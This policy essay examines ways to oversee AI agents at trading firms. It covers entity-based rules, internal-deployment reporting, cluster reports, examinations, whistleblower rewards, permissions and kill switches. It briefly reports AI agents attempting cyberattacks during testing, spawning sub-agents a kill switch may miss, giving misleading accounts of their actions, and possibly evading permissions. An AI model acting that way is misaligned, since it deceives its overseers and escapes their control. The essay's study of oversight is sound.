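- The Bank of England is simulating how AI agents might affect trading. The FCA's 2025 review of trading firms did not mention AI in its findings, and American guidance on banks' models leaves out agents.

### Rules for the company rather than the model

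In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they have. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a broadly capable model. Covered companies might have to disclose new capabilities at regular intervals, appoint a chief risk officer, or accept oversight as strict as nuclear inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these options.

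The argument for overseeing the whole firm, rather than only its model, comes partly from finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. One example its proponents give is a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money in financial markets. A rule about the model alone could miss dangers from the strategies, staff and other software around it. Knight Capital's losses support this argument, because they came from poor procedures as much as from faulty code.

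The sample rule would probably not cover Jane Street today. The firm's reported contract with Crusoe would cost about $2.6 billion a year, but computing for price models does not count toward the threshold. The rule's word "foreseeable" is broader than California's "designed", so a forecaster trained on huge amounts of text might count. An adapted agent would almost certainly fall below the threshold, because a firm could repeat the final stage of DeepSeek-V3's training a thousand times for about $10 million, or 1% of the threshold.

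A company could also try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend little, and admit that they have no very good answer to that problem.

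The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recommends that the US government define frontier models by their capabilities. Such a definition could include a cheaply adapted agent. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to find out what their models can do. Market-abuse law already gives trading firms a similar reason.

### Duties that begin with internal use

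Many AI developers' safety policies focus on testing models before public release, but a trading firm would never release its model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this kind of testing suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, such as cars. An AI agent used inside a firm can do harm as soon as someone gives it login credentials.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes five recommendations for internal deployment, including confidential disclosure to government agencies. It addresses AI companies and leaves out small specialised systems, so most price models would be outside its scope. Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), would require frontier companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. The Center for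 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models before release, could also start testing earlier. Delaney and Acharya compare internal models to dangerous germs in a laboratory, which the law regulates even though nobody sells them to the public.

Trading firms already do something similar with new trading algorithms, which they test and introduce gradually. But a research agent can work for months without going through this process, because it never places an order.

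It can also be hard to tell when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that companies change internal systems continuously. California and New York require regular summaries of internal-use risks, but neither state specifies which changes require a new disclosure between summaries. A trading firm that constantly retrains its models could dispute indefinitely which changes it must disclose.

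A rule for trading firms could require a report when a firm gives an AI agent new permissions, such as a company email account, internet access or authority to spend money, instead of for each new model version. Someone makes that decision on a particular day, however often the agent's model changes afterwards. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for reports under the Californian, New York and European rules, which should make such reports cheaper to write.

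### Reports on chips and checks on cloud customers

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Regulators need information to decide whom to oversee, but only oversight can compel firms to provide it. A bill in Congress, for example, would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

Reports on large computing clusters could give them a list. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^20 operations a second, about ten times the capacity of Jane Street's Texas site. At 10^19, the Texas site would just qualify if its chips are GB200s:

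4,032 × 2.5×10^15 ≈ 1.01×10^19 operations a second.

Quadrature's 2,000 GPUs, at 10^15 operations a second each, would reach only a fifth of that threshold. A lower threshold would cover more trading firms, but also more universities and drug companies.

Cloud providers could check their customers too, much as banks do. CoreWeave would ask Jane Street what it planned to train, then report the answer or the refusal. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that computing suppliers could help oversee large deployments of agents that would otherwise have no outside overseer.

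Checks by cloud providers would not cover data centres that a trading firm owns, such as those of Jane Street or Hudson River Trading. Burdensome checks would also give the most secretive firms another reason to buy chips instead of renting them. Requiring the owner of the hardware to report on it would avoid both problems, and officials could compare the reports with chip sales and electricity connections.

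Neither measure shows what the chips compute, and a firm can adapt a model with very few of them. According to Caputo (2025), regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used in its first stage of training, but there is growing evidence that this period is ending. Regulators would therefore do best to use a cluster report as a list of firms to write to. The report would be far simpler than the Consolidated Audit Trail, because a firm would need only a line or two for each site.

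### Confidential examination

An examiner can learn things that a firm would not think to report. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-funded body that would write rules for frontier developers and examine them under government supervision. Even models used only inside a company would have to pass the body's safety tests. In July 2026, Thomas writes, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator under the SEC. The voluntary White House Accord followed in September.

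Many trading groups already answer to FINRA through their brokers, so the arrangement would be familiar. But Thomas thinks the SEC, despite its unmatched experience supervising bodies like FINRA, lacks the technical skill and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the new supervisor around CAISI. At a trading firm, the financial supervisor could arrange access and explain the business while CAISI's specialists ran the tests. The FCA and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could divide the work the same way.

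The FCA's review of ten trading firms is good evidence for outside examination, but such examination has limits. Years of criticism from the PRA did not prevent Citigroup's mistaken order. AISI's experience with Claude Mythos 5 also shows that a badly isolated test can cause the harm it is meant to investigate.

Trading firms would object that their secrets might leak, as they objected when the CFTC sought their source code. But an examiner could test whether an agent can break into computers without seeing any trading signals, by giving it tasks on an isolated machine at the firm and taking away only the results. If the agent's training included confidential strategies, the firm's staff could check that the results did not reveal them before the examiner took them away.

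Aldridge and Krawciw propose a way to check trading models that requires similarly limited access. Their measure detects whether a model's decisions have drifted from those its firm approved. Without seeing the model's weights, an examiner could use recorded decisions and costs to calculate an upper limit on the resulting losses, and could replay decisions through the software to get an exact figure. This would help with a price model, but would not reveal whether an agent could hack.

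An industry-funded examiner might also come to serve the industry. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent board members a majority of two or three seats. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. But industry involvement brings expertise. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and cites FINRA as an example of a framework that keeps pace with its industry.

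Expert examiners are expensive. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for an experienced AI engineer, a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year, about a tenth of the forecast cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2025.

Thomas's plan would also cover some adapted agents. A company in the United States that used a foreign open-weight model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities. This could apply to a trading firm that built an agent from a Chinese model. But a signed declaration guarantees little, as Knight's faulty certificate shows.

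### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

The SEC and CFTC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the agencies collect in a case with penalties above $1 million. The outsider who analysed Navinder Sarao's orders could expect such a reward. The AI laws in California and New York don't pay for information. California's protects some employees from retaliation, while New York's has no whistleblower section. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect employees but not pay them.

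Copying the SEC's rewards of 10 to 30 percent of penalties would not help much. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even if a case qualified, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. Jane Street advertises salaries of about $300,000, and someone who reported the firm might never work in the industry again. A fixed reward, or penalties that grew with a company's revenue, would be a stronger incentive.

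Trade secrets create another problem. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees confidentially give secrets to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. But building a highly capable agent is not illegal, so an employee who believed a system was dangerous but suspected no violation might have no protection for revealing how it worked. California's law covers some such dangers, but it would probably not protect most programmers at a trading firm who reported them.

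Rewards for whistleblowers might tempt people to collect secrets or make weak accusations. The SEC's programme limits this by paying only after a successful case. A similar programme for AI could pay only after specialists had confirmed the danger. Officials would also have to ban separation agreements that, like Two Sigma's, could deter complaints.

### Registers, permissions and kill switches

Chan and colleagues recommend identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. Their recommendations cover agents used only inside the organisation that built them, and they note that such information may be particularly important in banks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden advises financial institutions to keep a central list of AI systems. A trading firm could use such a list to record who is responsible for each agent, which model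 it uses, what it is allowed to do and where its logs are.

Strict permissions would probably prevent more harm than the register. An agent that cleans price data needs to read files, but not to send email or open accounts. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its stated reason was usually an obstacle of this sort. Finance also offers good evidence for such limits. At Citigroup, limits that traders could not override blocked more than half of the mistaken order. The Two Sigma case shows the harm that can result when staff can change live models without permission.

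A kill switch for a trading algorithm only has to cancel orders and block new ones, but an AI agent may have started other agents that also need to be stopped. If it starts ten and each of those starts ten more, a switch that stops only the first leaves 110 running. Chan and colleagues warn that we have no reliable way to tell when an agent has created another. A firm should therefore be able to withdraw passwords and network access from the whole group. It should also practise doing so, because Knight's staff had to improvise and made things worse.

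Aldridge and Krawciw would trigger the switch with signals from inside the model rather than the confidence it reports. That is sensible because agents in the experiments gave misleading accounts of their actions.

Finally, firms could report any attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions or act against an outsider, even if the attempt failed. New York's 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents could serve as a model for the deadline. These reports would cover near misses and small failures, which can be valuable warnings, as Knight's earlier accident with test data could have been.

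Monitoring that produces too many warnings can fail, as it did at Citigroup, where staff disregarded hundreds of them. Logs are also worth stealing, because they record what researchers are working on. A firm could keep the logs on its own computers, let examiners read them there, and report only serious events.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, go further and propose that regulators run monitoring agents that collect anonymised data from many financial firms. This could help find collusion that no single firm's records reveal. But a few firms dominate some markets, so a competitor who obtained the data might easily guess which firm they came from.

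### Lenders, insurers and auditors

Private companies sometimes get information from trading firms before regulators do. Jane Street told prospective lenders about its $15 billion loss because it wanted to borrow from them. Lenders could also ask for an independent report on a firm's AI agents. An insurer that covered a firm's liability for cyberattacks on third parties would have a direct financial reason to ask what the firm's agents were permitted to do.

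This pressure is limited. Jane Street's new debt from the same refinancing is private, which means fewer outsiders will receive regular accounts. Lenders care about repayment, so a very profitable agent could reassure them. A firm that earns $40 billion a year can also do without insurance.

Outside auditors could look for dangers that don't affect repayment. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorises. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A proprietary trading firm has no such customers, so it would gain nothing from this protection.

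*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes making the arrangement compulsory. Companies would have to buy oversight from competing private regulators, and the government would set the results those regulators must achieve. The paper discusses the risk that a regulator might go easy on the companies that pay it, and cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. If the government assigned an auditor to each firm, the auditor would have less reason to please the firm.

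Most auditors would find little to audit yet. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. Proprietary trading firms do not make these disclosures. The same study's figure that 88% of finance professionals have no working governance of AI agents deserves little weight, because it comes from a LinkedIn poll that anyone could choose to answer.

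### The case for adding nothing

No trading firm is known to have a highly capable autonomous system, and most have good reasons not to train one. New rules would certainly impose costs, but the harm they are meant to prevent may never occur. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have very little technical skill to spare and should concentrate it on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. While the rules for even the frontier companies are this weak, it would be odd to send scarce experts to a hedge fund first.

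Supervisors could also do damage. A leak might destroy a strategy worth billions, and an approval from an examiner who did not understand the system could falsely reassure people. Meanwhile, trading firms risk their owners' money, have long experience of stopping faulty software and guard their networks carefully. If an agent damages another company, that company can sue.

Whether oversight is worth its cost depends heavily on the kind of rule. Suppose there are 120 firms and the accident to be prevented would cost $1 billion. A yearly questionnaire costing each firm $50,000 would cost $6 million in total, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the accident by 0.6 percentage points. Full examinations of every firm, at $2 million each, would cost $240 million and would have to lower that chance by 24 points, which is hardly believable. Examining only the five firms with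 the most chips and the most powerful agents would cost $10 million and would have to lower it by one point, which may still be too much to expect if the accident is very unlikely. All three would be easier to justify if the possible harm were larger.

The argument for doing nothing is therefore strong against intensive supervision of every trading firm, but much weaker against cheap measures. It is not very reassuring that no trading firm is known to have built an advanced system, because outsiders would probably not recognise one. Firms bear their own trading losses but not all the harm they cause to others. Delaney and Acharya similarly argue that AI companies invest too little in security because part of the benefit goes to their competitors. Victims also cannot sue unless they know who caused the damage.

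### Comparing the proposals

The table compares the measures for the three scenarios described earlier: a narrow system that predicts prices, a rented or adapted general agent, and a frontier system that a trading firm trains itself. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Intrusiveness | Narrow price system | Rented or adapted agent | Independently trained frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
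| Rules based on AI spending | High for a few firms | Depends on the duties | No | Rarely; adapting a model is too cheap | Yes, above the threshold |
| Duties at internal use | Moderate | Moderate | Only if the rules include narrow systems | Yes, if the firm reports it | Yes, if the firm reports it |
| Cluster reports | Low | Low | Show the chips but not their use | No | Show the chips, which gives officials a reason to ask |
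| Checks on cloud customers | Low to moderate | Moderate | Only on rented chips | Rarely | Only on rented chips |
| Confidential examination | High | High | Only if examiners also study trading models | Yes, at the firms they visit | Yes, at the firms they visit |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Low | Low | If staff recognise misconduct | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward; a larger team makes this likelier |
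| Registers, permissions, kill switches and incident reports | Moderate | Moderate | Limit the damage from bad orders | Yes; permissions work even if no outsider knows of the agent | Partly; a very capable system might get around them |
| Lenders, insurers and auditors | Low for the public | Varies | If losses threaten repayment | Only if someone requires a technical audit | Only if someone requires a technical audit |
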